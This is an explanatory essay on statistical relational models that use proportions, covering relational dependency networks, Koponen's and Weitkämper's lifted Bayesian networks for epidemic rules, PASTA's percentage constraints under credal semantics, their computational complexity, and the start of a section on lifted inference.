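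A later use compares one individual's frequencies with those of a class. Gao and Zhu, in *From Relational Statistics to Degrees of Belief*, describe a search for unusual footballers in a group of strikers with some goalkeepers mixed in. The top-ranked player was Edin Džeko, who is a striker rather than a goalkeeper. He was unusual in that his dribbling efficiency was low in 16% of his matches, compared with 50% for the class.

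### Using the percentages for one film

Direct inference from a class-level network is enough for an individual with no known links, but not for one with several. *Fast Learning of Relational Dependency Networks* explains this with an example about 12-year-olds. Half of them have read Harry Potter, and the share is 60% among those with a randomly chosen friend who has read it. Joe has two friends who have both read it. We can't set a degree of belief about Joe from these percentages alone, because we still need a rule for combining the information from his two friends.

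Markov logic and similar models add up the evidence from every link. Suppose a film is equally likely to be a drama or an action film, and that 60% of the cast are women in dramas and 40% in action films. Each woman in the cast multiplies the odds of a drama by 1.5, and each man divides them by 1.5. With 70 women and 30 men, the odds for a drama are 1.5^40, or about 11 million to 1. These odds are far too high, because directors don't choose each member of a cast independently.

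Schulte's alternative uses proportions in place of counts. The model averages the log-probabilities over the cast, as if we had drawn one member at random:

ln(odds of a drama) = 0.7 × ln 1.5 − 0.3 × ln 1.5 = 0.4 × ln 1.5.

| Cast | Probability of a drama, using counts | Using proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 women, 3 men | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 70 women, 30 men | almost 1 | 0.54 |

Proportions also keep different kinds of evidence on one scale. A film has one country of origin and perhaps 100 actors, so with counts the actors outweigh the country. Fitting can reduce the actors' weight, but a single weight can't suit both a cast of five and a cast of 100. The drawback of proportions is that they ignore the size of the cast, even though 70 women out of 100 is better evidence than 7 out of 10. The best answer is probably somewhere between counts and proportions, depending on how strongly members of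 the same cast resemble each other.

*Fast Learning of Relational Dependency Networks* reports that proportions have predicted better than counts in practice, and another group independently reached the same conclusion. Gao and Zhu report that this approach was competitive in accuracy with two methods that combine many small decision trees. On a film database with about a million rows, learning took 10 seconds per predicate, while the other two methods needed more than 24 hours. On the small Mondial database it was slower, taking 102 seconds against 27 and 42 for the other methods.

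The main drawback is that the predictions can be inconsistent with each other. In the example, changing one of ten actors from a man to a woman multiplies the odds of a drama by 2.25^(1/10), or about 1.08. But for an actor who has appeared in only that film, learning that it is a drama rather than an action film multiplies the odds that the actor is a woman by 2.25. In any probability distribution over worlds, these two factors must be equal, since both measure the same association with everything else held fixed. So no distribution gives both predictions, and someone who bet at these probabilities would be open to a Dutch book.

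Using counts avoids this, because the predictions then all come from one distribution. *Fast Learning of Relational Dependency Networks* presents this as a choice between accuracy and consistency. Programs can still reason with inconsistent predictions by repeatedly updating each fact given the others, and this often works well. Kuželka and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the class-level percentages in Schulte's networks. They point out that these networks have no underlying model of individuals, so it is unclear whether there is always a distribution over possible worlds that would produce those percentages.

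## How can a belief depend on the proportion of a population?

The predictions about films were inconsistent because the cast and the genre influenced each other. The arrows of a Bayesian network never form a loop, so a belief in the network can depend on a proportion while all the answers still come from one distribution over possible worlds.

Weitkämper gives two examples from epidemics. A health authority may close schools once 1% of the population is infected, so the belief that schools will be open next week depends on whether a proportion has crossed a threshold. The risk from a mosquito bite instead rises steadily with the share of mosquitoes that carry the disease. Noisy-or and relational logistic regression fit neither case well because they use the number of individuals, not the proportion, so ten infected people would count the same in a village of 200 as in a city of a million.

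### Conditions on percentages

The logician Vera Koponen (2020), in *Conditional probability logic, lifted bayesian networks and almost sure quantifier elimination*, extends first-order logic with formulas that compare two proportions:

‖φ | ψ‖ᵧ ≥ ‖θ | τ‖ᵧ + r.

Here ‖φ | ψ‖ᵧ is the share of individuals y with property φ among those with property ψ, and r is a fixed margin. (A second form puts the margin on the left.) If the proportion on the right is zero, the formula means "at least r". Some conditions about an epidemic are:

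- ‖Ill(x)‖ₓ ≥ 0.01: at least 1% of the population is ill.
- ‖Ill(x) | Pupil(x, s)‖ₓ ≥ 0.05: at least 5% of the pupils at school s are ill.
- ‖Ill(x) | Pupil(x, s)‖ₓ ≥ ‖Ill(x)‖ₓ + 0.02: the share of ill pupils at school s is at least two percentage points above the share in the population.

Formulas can also contain other proportions, as in "at least half of the schools in the area have a share of ill pupils no higher than that of school s". The logic applies only to finite domains and gives every individual the same weight, so each proportion is a count divided by a total. Unlike Bacchus's logic, it has no way to multiply two proportions.

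A comparison is false if one of its classes is empty. For a school without pupils, "at least 5% of the pupils are ill" and "at most 5% of the pupils are ill" are therefore both false. To cover every school, a modeller should write the second case as "not (at least 5%)".

Koponen's own example concerns the rule "if a third or more of your friends are mathematicians, you are one too". The formula states that at least half of all people satisfy this rule:

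‖(‖M(y) | F(x, y)‖ᵧ ≥ 1/3) → M(x)‖ₓ ≥ 1/2.

This is true in a town without any mathematicians, because everyone there satisfies the rule automatically, as the worms in the garden satisfied "if x is a bird, x flies". Someone who means that half of the people with many mathematician friends are mathematicians themselves should make those people the reference class, which the logic also allows:

‖M(x) | ‖M(y) | F(x, y)‖ᵧ ≥ 1/3‖ₓ ≥ 1/2.

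### A village that closes its schools

In Koponen's lifted Bayesian networks, the arrows link relations. Each relation has a list of conditions written in this logic, each with a probability. The conditions can mention only relations with arrows leading to that relation, and exactly one condition must hold for each individual. The probability that an individual has a property is the one attached to the condition that holds for that individual.

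Here is a small model of school closures, with made-up numbers:

| Relation | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| x is ill in week 1 | always | 0.005 |
| Schools close after week 1 | ‖Ill₁(x)‖ₓ ≥ 0.01 | 1 |
| | not (‖Ill₁(x)‖ₓ ≥ 0.01) | 0 |
| x is ill in week 2 | schools are closed | 0.002 |
| | schools are open | 0.005 |

In a village of 200 people, 1% is two people. The probability that nobody is ill in week 1 is 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.367, and the probability that exactly one person is ill is 200 × 0.005 × 0.995¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.369. Schools therefore close with probability 1 − 0.367 − 0.369 ≈ 0.264, although the expected share of ill people is only half the threshold. If we learn that Ann is ill, one more case is enough, and the probability of closure rises to 1 − 0.995¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.63. Without that news, the probability that Ann is ill in week 2 is

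0.264 × 0.002 + 0.736 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0042.

Weitkämper describes a fuller policy, in which a school or workplace closes if one of its own members tests positive or if 0.1% of the whole population does. People who attend the same open school or workplace are more likely to meet and infect each other. According to Weitkämper, these networks can express all the intervention rules summarised by the developers of Indemics, a system for simulating epidemics.

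Weitkämper also proves that every such network has an equivalent version in which all the randomness comes from independent facts, like the coins in ProbLog. In week 2, each villager would have one coin for open schools and another for closed schools, and logical rules would determine which coin applies. Unlike ordinary ProbLog rules, these rules can depend on a percentage.

### Functions in place of thresholds

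Koponen's conditions can approximate the mosquito example if we divide the possible proportions of carriers into intervals and give each its own probability. But the belief then jumps at every boundary, and we have to specify ten probabilities for ten intervals, even if the underlying relationship is a straight line.

Weitkämper's functional lifted Bayesian networks use a function instead of a list of conditions. For each relation R, the modeller chooses some first-order formulas χ₁, …, χₖ about the relations with arrows leading to R, and a continuous function f that turns k proportions into a probability. Then

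P(R(a)) = f(‖χ₁(a, y)‖ᵧ, …, ‖χₖ(a, y)‖ᵧ).

A relation with no incoming arrows has a fixed probability. Weitkämper discusses several kinds of function:

- Linear: f = (w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ)/k + c, with weights that keep the result between 0 and 1.
- Logistic: f = sigmoid(w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ + c).
- Distance from an optimum: f = α exp(−β(x − p)²), where p is the best proportion, α is the probability at that proportion, and β controls how quickly the probability falls on either side.

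The last kind would suit a guest who enjoys a party most when half the other guests are strangers. One example of each, for a single proportion x, gives these probabilities:

| x | Linear: 0.4x | Logistic: sigmoid(4x − 3) | Optimum: 0.9 exp(−8(x − 0.5)²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

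Suppose there are ten mosquitoes, each a carrier with probability 0.2, independently of the others. A randomly chosen mosquito bites Ann, another randomly chosen one bites Ben, and each bite infects with probability 0.4F, where F is the share of carriers. Ann's probability of infection is 0.4 × E[F] = 0.08. For a given F, the two infections are independent, so the probability of both is

0.4² × E[F²] = 0.16 × (0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8/10) = 0.16 × 0.056 ≈ 0.009.

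If we learn that Ann is infected, the expected share of carriers rises from 20% to 28%, so Ben's probability of infection rises from 0.08 to 0.00896/0.08 = 0.112. Besides using the frequency of carriers to form beliefs about individuals, the network uses evidence about individuals to revise beliefs about that frequency.

With a linear function, Ann's probability depends only on the expected share, so it would also be 0.08 with a thousand mosquitoes. A curved function makes the probability depend on how the share varies as well. Suppose a party has two other guests, each a stranger with probability 0.5. The expected share of strangers is then the ideal 0.5, but half the time the guests are both strangers or both friends. The probability of enjoying the party is 0.9 when exactly one guest is a stranger and 0.12 otherwise, so overall it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.51.

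Because f must be continuous, a functional network cannot model a rule that closes schools at exactly 1%, although a steep curve can approximate it. Continuity also rules out some conditional proportions, such as the share of Ann's contacts who are ill. This share is the proportion of people who are ill contacts of hers divided by the proportion who are her contacts, and it has no continuous extension to the case where she has no contacts. Koponen's logic handles the ratio but allows only thresholds. A realistic epidemic model would need both kinds of dependence, and I see no obstacle to mixing the two formalisms, since both become ordinary Bayesian networks once we fix the domain.

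### Two questions about one epidemic

Weitkämper contrasts two questions: how likely a particular person is to be infected, and how likely the infected share of the population is to reach 1% in the next four weeks. The answer to the first is a degree of belief about an individual (Type 2 in Halpern's classification), and the answer to the second is a degree of belief about a relative frequency (Type 3).

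We can answer the second question for the village by repeating the rules for weeks 3 and 4. Take it to mean that at least 1% of the villagers are ill in at least one of the four weeks. Until that happens, schools stay open, so each week has the same probability of 0.264 of reaching 1%. The answer is

1 − 0.736⁴ ≈ 0.71.

As with agents A and B, each person's probability alone does not determine the answer. If each week either the whole village fell ill (with probability 0.005) or nobody did, Ann's probability for week 1 would be the same, but the answer would be only 1 − 0.995⁴ ≈ 0.02.

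We can answer both questions with any distribution over possible worlds, including one from ProbLog or Markov logic. Weitkämper classifies the two new formalisms as Type 3 because proportions also appear in the rules that define the distribution. I think this is a fair use of the term, but it describes the modelling language more than the results, which are still probabilities of possible worlds.

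### Earlier ways to use proportions

Modellers could make beliefs depend on proportions before either of these proposals. *Relational Bayesian Networks* (Jaeger 2013, first presented in 1997) uses combination functions, which turn any finite collection of numbers between 0 and 1 into a single number in that range. Noisy-or and the arithmetic mean are both examples. If each mosquito that is a carrier contributes 1 and every other mosquito contributes 0, the mean is the proportion of carriers, and multiplying it by 0.4 gives the model of Ann's bite.

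Jaeger's definition of a combination function is broad enough to include "1 if the mean is at least 0.01, and 0 otherwise", so these networks could already describe school closures. Koponen and Weitkämper instead focus on kinds of dependence whose behaviour in large populations they could work out.

Another approach keeps the weights of relational logistic regression but divides each by the number of groundings its formula could have. Weitkämper (2021), in *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression*, defines

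P(Q(a)) = sigmoid(w₁n₁/N₁ + w₂n₂/N₂ + …),

where nᵢ is the number of true groundings of formula i that concern a, and Nᵢ is the number of possible ones. Since nᵢ/Nᵢ is a proportion, this is a functional network with a logistic function. For a single domain size, scaling changes nothing that we couldn't achieve by choosing other weights. It matters when we use the same weights for another size.

*Domain-Size Aware Markov Logic Networks* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) had already scaled weights in Markov logic, but scaling causes a problem there. Suppose the formula "if there is an outbreak, then x is ill" has weight ln 9, and there are 200 villagers. The outbreak is connected to 200 villagers, but each villager is connected to only one outbreak, and the method divides the weight by the larger number, 200. This stops the villagers from overwhelming the belief about the outbreak, but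 it also makes the outbreak's effect on each villager 200 times weaker. The probability that a villager is ill during an outbreak falls from 0.9 to 0.503. No single divisor works in both directions. In models with arrows, each formula influences only one relation, so the problem doesn't arise.

Whether to use proportions or counts depends on the subject. Weitkämper's example is a lake whose pollution depends on the proportion of its tributaries that are polluted and on the number of people who pollute it directly. With made-up weights, the probability that the lake is polluted could be

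sigmoid(−3 + 4 × share of polluted tributaries + 0.5 × number of polluters).

If half the tributaries are polluted and two people pollute the lake, the probability is 0.5. Doubling the number of tributaries while half remain polluted does not change the probability, but doubling the number of polluters raises it to 0.73.

### Learning the numbers from data

With complete data, we can set each probability in Koponen's networks to the matching frequency, as in other models with arrows. With missing data, Weitkämper recommends expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing facts from the current probabilities and updating the probabilities from those estimates. But if schools never closed during the recorded weeks, we can't estimate the probability of illness when they are closed, however much data we have from those weeks. The modeller needs records from populations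 or weeks on both sides of the threshold.

Functions need several populations for a similar reason. Suppose that 10% of the mosquitoes near one village are carriers, that 10% of the villagers are infected, and that the model is sigmoid(w × share of carriers + c). The data tell us only that

0.1w + c = ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.20.

Setting w = 0 and c = −2.20 fits perfectly, and so does setting w = 10 and c = −3.20, although mosquitoes are irrelevant in the first case and important in the second. Recording more people in the same village does not help us choose between them, because everyone there faces the same share of carriers. If a second village has 30% carriers and 20% infected people, we get a second equation, and solving both equations gives w ≈ 4.05 and c ≈ −2.60.

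Even two villages aren't enough to show that a logistic function is the right choice, because the straight line 0.5x + 0.05 fits them equally well. Where 90% of mosquitoes are carriers, the line predicts that 50% of people are infected, while the logistic function predicts 74%. One population can be enough if the proportion differs between individuals, for example if it is the share of the population that each person has met.

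A practical advantage of proportions is that random sampling preserves them. Weitkämper considers a population of 1,000 in which 100 individuals have one property and 100 have another, and the probability of the second depends on the number who have the first. A weight on this number, fitted to a sample of 100 with ten of each, gives the correct probability of 10% in the sample but less than one in a billion in the full population. A weight on the proportion would be the same for the sample and the population.

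If a function is differentiable in its parameters, a program can learn them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them to improve the fit. Choosing the formulas is harder. *Structure Learning for Relational Logistic Regression* (2018) uses gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding many small rules, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Weitkämper thinks this could work for functional networks too, but expects the search to be difficult for Koponen's networks, because conditions on proportions add so many possible formulas.

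Weitkämper's paper on functional networks reports no experiments, so the evidence on real data comes from simpler models that use proportions. Schulte, Khosravi and colleagues (2012), in *Random Regression for Bayes Nets Applied to Relational Data*, compared counts and proportions on five databases. With proportions, weights taken directly from observed frequencies predicted about as well as optimised weights and took seconds instead of hours to compute. The same simple weights did worse with counts. Mittal and colleagues report significant gains from scaled weights on three benchmark Markov logic networks. Chen et al. (2024), in *Understanding Domain-Size Generalization in Markov Logic Networks*, found on four datasets that reducing the variance of a network's parameters, which scaling helps to do, improved predictions across domain sizes.

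*Statistical Relational Structure Learning with Scaled Weight Parameters* (Weitkämper, Ravdin and Fabry, 2023) reports the most informative test, which used an artificial social network. Scaled weights did better than ordinary ones when people's number of connections grew with the population, and worse when it stayed constant. The second result makes sense because someone with ten friends in a village probably has about ten in a city too, and dividing those friends' influence by the city's population reduces it to almost nothing. A functional network that uses shares of the whole population would have the same weakness, so a modeller should check how connections grow before choosing either approach.

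## How can a frequency be imposed on every possible world?

In a functional network, random choices determine the proportion in each world. Someone who already knows a percentage needs a model in which that percentage restricts which worlds are possible. If we are certain that at least 60% of birds fly, every world in which fewer fly should have probability zero. Matching the 60% on average doesn't guarantee that these worlds are ruled out.

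In the language PASTA, which Azzolini and colleagues introduced in 2022, a modeller can write the condition as

(fly(X) | bird(X))[0.6, 1].

The numbers in brackets are the smallest and largest share of birds that may fly. (Azzolini and colleagues shorten this to [0.6], which is also how Kern-Isberner and Thimm write "60% on average", so the same line means different things in the two systems.)

A statement can also cover pairs. Belle's modeller, who had seen that 80% of smokers' friends smoke, could write (smokes(Y) | smokes(X), friend(X, Y))[0.8, 1], and the program would count pairs of friends. The same program can contain degrees of belief about individuals, such as 0.1::fly(1).

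### Answer sets

PASTA translates each statement into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which one program can have several solutions, called answer sets or stable models. An answer set satisfies all the rules and includes only what they force it to include. The statement that at least 60% of birds fly becomes a rule and a constraint. The rule is

```
fly(X) ; not_fly(X) :- bird(X).
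```

The semicolon means "or", so every bird either flies or doesn't. A set in which Tweety both flies and doesn't fly would also satisfy the rule, but it isn't an answer set, because removing one of the two facts leaves a smaller set that still satisfies the rule. The constraint counts the flying birds and all the birds, and discards every candidate in which fewer than 60% of the birds fly. An upper limit below 100% would require a second constraint of the same form.

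With four birds, the rule allows 16 combinations. The constraint keeps only the five in which three or four birds fly, since 60% of four is 2.4.

### Lower and upper probabilities

Suppose we aren't sure which individuals are birds. The program

```
0.4::bird(1..4).
(fly(X) | bird(X))[0.6, 1].
```

makes each of four individuals a bird with probability 0.4, independently of the others. As in ProbLog, these random facts give 2⁴ = 16 selections, each with a probability that we get by multiplying. Azzolini and colleagues call the selections worlds, but a selection settles only who is a bird. Each of its answer sets also settles who flies, so the answer sets are the possible worlds in the full sense.

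The program doesn't determine how to divide a selection's probability among its answer sets. Cozman and Mauá (2017), in *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs*, defend an approach that leaves this open, which they take from earlier work by Thomas Lukasiewicz and name the credal semantics, because a "credal set" is a set of probability distributions. It accepts every distribution that gives each selection its own probability and spreads that probability over the selection's answer sets in any way at all. The answer to a query q is then a range with these ends:

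lower P(q) = sum of P(selection) over the selections where q is true in every answer set

upper P(q) = sum of P(selection) over the selections where q is true in at least one answer set

A believer reaches the lower end of the range for q by giving each selection's whole probability to an answer set without q wherever one exists, and the upper end by giving it to an answer set with q wherever one exists. If every selection has exactly one answer set, the two ends are equal and the semantics reduces to the distribution semantics.

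Cozman and Mauá illustrate this with Dilbert, who is a man with probability 0.9. One rule makes a man single unless he is a husband, and another makes him a husband unless he is single. If Dilbert is a man, there are two answer sets, one for each status, and the program does not specify how to divide the 0.9 between them. The probability that Dilbert is a husband therefore lies between 0 and 0.9.

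### Four individuals

Individual 1 can't fly in the eight selections where it isn't a bird, so the probability that it flies depends on the other eight, which are as follows.

| Birds, counting individual 1 | Selections | Total probability | Birds that must fly | Answer sets where individual 1 flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0864 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.1728 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1152 | at least 2 | 3 of 4 |
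| 4 | 1 | 0.0256 | at least 3 | 4 of 5 |

The first two rows count towards both ends of the range and the last two only towards the upper end, so

lower P = 0.0864 + 0.1728 = 0.2592

upper P = 0.0864 + 0.1728 + 0.1152 + 0.0256 = 0.4.

The ordinary rule 0.6::fly(X) :- bird(X) gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is outside this range. The difference comes from rounding up to a whole number of birds. If there is only one bird, "at least 60%" requires it to fly. If there are two, both must fly, because one would be only 50%. Under the ordinary rule, a lone bird stays on the ground with probability 0.4, and overall the share of flying birds falls below 60% with probability 0.43.

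Evidence has a surprising effect. For a query q and evidence e, the lower end is

lower P(q | e) = lower P(q and e) / (lower P(q and e) + upper P(not q and e)),

and the upper end has the same form with "lower" and "upper" exchanged. If we learn that individual 2 flies, the ends for individual 1 are 0.0576/(0.0576 + 0.3424) = 0.144 and 0.16/(0.16 + 0.2016) ≈ 0.442. The range was 0.259 to 0.4 before, so the news has made the answer vaguer in both directions. With the ordinary rule, the probability stays at 0.24.

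### Ten individuals

If we change the program to ten individuals, the upper end is still 0.4. Individual 1 is sure to fly only if it is a bird and at most one of the other nine is, so

lower P = 0.4 × (0.6⁹ + 9 × 0.4 × 0.6⁸) ≈ 0.4 × 0.0705 ≈ 0.028.

With 20 individuals, the lower end drops to 0.0003. Once there are three birds, the 60% condition allows at least one not to fly, and nothing in the program prevents that bird from always being individual 1.

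If we then see that individual 1 is a bird, the range becomes 0.07 to 1. If we know that all ten individuals are birds, it becomes 0 to 1, so the statistic no longer limits what we may believe about individual 1. Direct inference would give at least 0.6, but the credal semantics doesn't assume that individual 1 is a typical bird.

The statistic still constrains the ten probabilities as a group. At least 60% of the birds fly in every world, and the expected number of birds is four, so the expected number of flying birds is at least 2.4. The ten individuals' probabilities of flying must therefore average at least 0.24, and anyone who assigns individual 1 a probability of 0.028 must assign higher probabilities to others. But a user who asks about the individuals one by one gets the range from 0.028 to 0.4 each time and can't see that the probabilities constrain one another.

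### Caution against a single number

Cozman and Mauá defend the use of probability ranges from what they call a "least commitment perspective", in which a program should give the tightest bounds that follow from its rules and probabilities alone. Their best example is a program whose answer sets are the ways to colour the points of a network with three colours so that linked points always differ. If the user hasn't expressed a preference among these colourings, there seems to be little reason for the program to favour some over others.

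Cozman and Mauá also consider a rival semantics that always gives a single distribution, but over three truth values: true, false and undefined. Under this semantics, whether Dilbert is a husband is undefined with probability 0.9. They rightly object that a user told this will want to know how probable it is that Dilbert is a husband in the undefined cases, and the semantics gives no sensible answer.

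Frequencies can also be only partly known, so that a probability has to be given as a range. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Azzolini, Riguzzi and Swift, 2025) describes an urn in which 30% of the balls are red, 10% are blue and the other 60% are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a blue ball is then between 10% and 70%, and we don't know enough to give a single number.

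The range in the urn example comes from missing statistics, so counting the yellow balls would remove it. The range for individual 1 also arises because the program doesn't treat the birds alike. Even if we learned that exactly six of the ten birds fly, the range for a given bird would still be 0 to 1. Adding the condition of exchangeability narrows the ranges a great deal. With ten individuals, it raises the lower end from 0.028 to 0.279.

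Maximum entropy goes further and gives one number. If the 60% only has to hold on average, that number is 0.24, the same as for the ordinary rule. We can also apply maximum entropy to a 60% minimum in every world, by choosing the highest-entropy distribution among those that the credal semantics accepts. The probabilities of the selections are fixed, so the entropy is highest when each selection's probability is spread evenly over its answer sets. Two other languages for probabilistic answer sets, P-log and smProbLog, spread probability in this way. With four individuals, this gives

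0.2592 + 0.1152 × 3/4 + 0.0256 × 4/5 ≈ 0.366.

| Individuals | Credal semantics | Individuals treated alike | Probability spread evenly | Ordinary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.336 to 0.4 | 0.379 to 0.4 | 0.384 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.259 to 0.4 | 0.355 to 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.028 to 0.4 | 0.279 to 0.4 | 0.304 | 0.24 |

Spreading probability evenly over the allowed worlds makes the same hidden assumption as random worlds. In a flock of ten birds, the statement allows any number from six to ten to fly, but there are 210 ways for six to fly and only one way for all ten. The expected number of flying birds is therefore about 6.6, close to the minimum, although "at least 60%" gives no reason to favour the low end.

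The width of a range matters only if different values in it would lead to different decisions. Take the invented treatment that does 10 units of good to people with a disease and 1 unit of harm to everyone, so that it is worth giving when the probability of disease is above 0.1. Suppose "bird" means "has a certain symptom" and "flies" means "has the disease". With four people, the whole range is above 0.1, so the doctor should give person 1 the treatment whichever distribution is right. With ten people, the range runs from 0.028 to 0.4, so the decision depends on the distribution. If we assume that the distribution treats people alike, the probability is 0.279, which is well above 0.1, and the doctor should give the treatment.

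The third column of the table seems the best reading for most uses of a statistic. People who quote a percentage without saying anything about individuals usually mean that they can't tell the individuals apart. But PASTA has no statement that expresses this reading, so the modeller has to choose between the wide range and a method that assumes more than symmetry.

### Percentages that a small flock can't match

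The credal semantics requires every selection to have at least one answer set. A single statement with only a minimum always meets this requirement, because the minimum is satisfied when all the birds fly, but a statement with both a minimum and a maximum may not meet it.

If the modeller writes [0.6, 0.6] to say that exactly 60% of birds fly, the number of birds has to be a multiple of five. With four individuals, the only selection that has an answer set is the one without any birds, which has probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. The remaining 87% of the probability belongs to selections with no possible world, so it counts towards neither "individual 1 flies" nor its negation. Discarding those selections and scaling up the rest, as P-log does with contradictory cases, would make it certain that there are no birds. Similarly, rounding made Peñaloza and Potyka's statistics about the drug imply that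 nobody took it.

Widening the range only partly solves the problem. If the range is 60% to 70%, the proportion of birds that fly can fall within it when there are three birds, but not when there are one, two or four. With four individuals, 72% of the probability is still lost. A range ten percentage points wide is guaranteed to contain a whole number of birds only when there are at least ten birds. The random-worlds method solved the same problem by letting the domain grow before shrinking the tolerances, but this isn't possible in a program about four particular individuals. Modellers should therefore check small classes before setting an upper limit, or leave the limit out.

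Empty classes cause no such trouble. Whether a statement about an empty class is true doesn't come up in the original translation into constraints, and Azzolini and Hecher (2025), in *Reasoning with Restricted Statistical Statements in Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, count such a statement as true. Koponen's logic uses the opposite convention, so a modeller who moves a condition from one system to the other may have to rewrite it.

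### How hard is it to compute the range?

The direct method lists all the selections and examines the answer sets of each, but Azzolini and colleagues' program avoids some of this work. For the query "individual 1 flies", it first finds that individual 1 must be a bird, which removes half of the selections. For each remaining selection, it needs at most two answer sets, one in which the query is true and one in which it is false. In their tests, it was faster and could handle more random facts than PASOCS, the only other exact solver they knew of for programs of this kind. But each additional random fact can still double the number of selections, and 40 facts give about a trillion.

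Azzolini and Hecher proved that this difficulty comes from the problem itself rather than the method. They studied programs containing only random facts and statistical statements, after replacing the variables with individuals. Deciding whether the lower probability of a query reaches a given value is complete for the class PP with a second-level oracle, meaning that the problem belongs to this class and is as hard as any problem in it. PP is the class of problems that ask whether at least half of an exponentially long list of cases pass a quick test. A second-level oracle is an imaginary procedure that instantly answers questions of the form "is there a choice of these values such that, for every choice of those, a condition holds?"

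All these layers occur in PASTA. The list consists of the selections, and the test for each is whether the query is true in every answer set. Recognising an answer set also requires checking that no smaller set satisfies the rules. Probabilistic answer set programs with every construct allowed are in the same class, so restricting the language to percentages doesn't make the worst case easier. An earlier workshop paper by the same two researchers, *A First Journey into the Complexity of Statistical Statements in Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2024), placed the problem one level lower. It assumed that the alternatives in a rule never depend on each other in a circle, but the later proof constructs a program in which they do.

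These results concern the worst case. The bird program has no such circles and is much simpler than the programs in the proof. Still, no general-purpose solver can be fast on every PASTA program unless many computational problems that researchers believe are hard turn out to be easy.

Azzolini and Hecher then looked for programs whose structure makes them easier to solve. A program can be drawn as a network that links any two statements occurring in the same rule, and the network's treewidth k measures how far it is from a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a network in which every pair is linked has the largest possible treewidth. When k is small, an algorithm can process the program in pieces and store only a little at each step. Its running time grows modestly with the length of the program but very quickly with k. Programs that state a percentage for a whole population benefit least, because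 the constraint for that percentage mentions every individual and so links the statements about all of them.

They also gave lower limits on the running time, which match their algorithms:

| Programs | Inference is complete for | Supposed limit: no algorithm has a running time of |
|---|---|---|
| All PASTA programs | PP with a second-level oracle | 2^(2^(2^o(k))) × a polynomial |
| Without negation | PP with an NP oracle | 2^(2^o(k)) × a polynomial |
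| Facts and ordinary rules only | PP | 2^o(k) × a polynomial |

Here o(k) stands for any function that grows more slowly than k, and the polynomial is in the length of the program. With k = 3, and with k in place of o(k), the towers come to 8 in the bottom row, 256 in the middle row and 2^256, a number with 78 digits, in the top row.

The last column depends on the exponential time hypothesis, which is false. The hypothesis was that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n statements in time 2^o(n). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold together, where each condition requires at least one of three statements to have a specified truth value. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents an algorithm that also counts the solutions, along with a version of the result in Lean,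 a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n), only slightly less than exponential.

The limits in the last column are therefore no longer supported. They could still be true, because the running time of a faster method for 3-SAT is measured by the number of statements, which can be far larger than the treewidth, so such a method doesn't directly yield a faster one for PASTA. But Azzolini and Hecher's claim that their algorithms can't be improved much needs a new argument. The completeness results in the middle column are unaffected, because their proofs translate one problem into another and assume nothing about how fast either can be solved.

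Users of PASTA won't notice any difference for now. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it does no better than trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a size no computer could store.

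## How can such models be computed without listing every world?

A model with n yes-or-no facts has 2^n possible worlds, and a relation adds a fact for every ordered pair of individuals. "Smokes" and "is a friend of" among ten people already make 110 facts and about 10^33 worlds. Most of the earlier calculations about flocks did not need a list of worlds because the birds were interchangeable. A world's probability then depends only on how many birds fly, so the 2^n worlds for n birds fall into n + 1 cases. The case with k flying birds contains C(n, k) worlds, the number of ways to choose k birds from n.

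The shortcut works even when nothing in the model is independent. Niepert and Van den Broeck (2014), in *Tractability through Exchangeability*, use a Markov logic network with the single formula "x smokes and y smokes", which links everyone to everyone else. If k people smoke, the formula is true for k² pairs, counting each smoker paired with themselves. With a weight of ln 2 and three people, the cases are:

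| Smokers | Worlds | Weight of each world | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| 3 | 1 | 512 | 512 |

The weights sum to 567. Ann smokes in one third of the worlds with one smoker, two thirds of the worlds with two, and the single world with three, so she smokes with probability (2 + 32 + 512)/567 ≈ 0.96. For 100 people, the table would have 101 rows, while a list of the worlds would have 2^100 entries.

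This model's network has the largest possible treewidth, so algorithms that rely on low treewidth can't compute it efficiently. Niepert and Van den Broeck conclude that exchangeability makes models easy to compute in a different way from independence, and that the two can be combined. This helps with percentages, because a statement such as "at least 60% of birds fly" links all the individuals in the same way, even though linking them all makes the treewidth high.

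With several properties, we count how many people have each combination. Smoking and cancer give four combinations, and for 100 people there are 176,851 possible sets of counts, compared with about 10^60 worlds.

### From Poole to model counting

Lifted inference computes probabilities by treating interchangeable individuals as groups. David Poole started this work in 2003 by adapting variable elimination, a standard algorithm that removes uncertain facts one at a time. For each fact, it adds up the cases where the fact is true and where it is false, and stores the result in a table. Poole's version does this once for a whole group of facts with identical tables.

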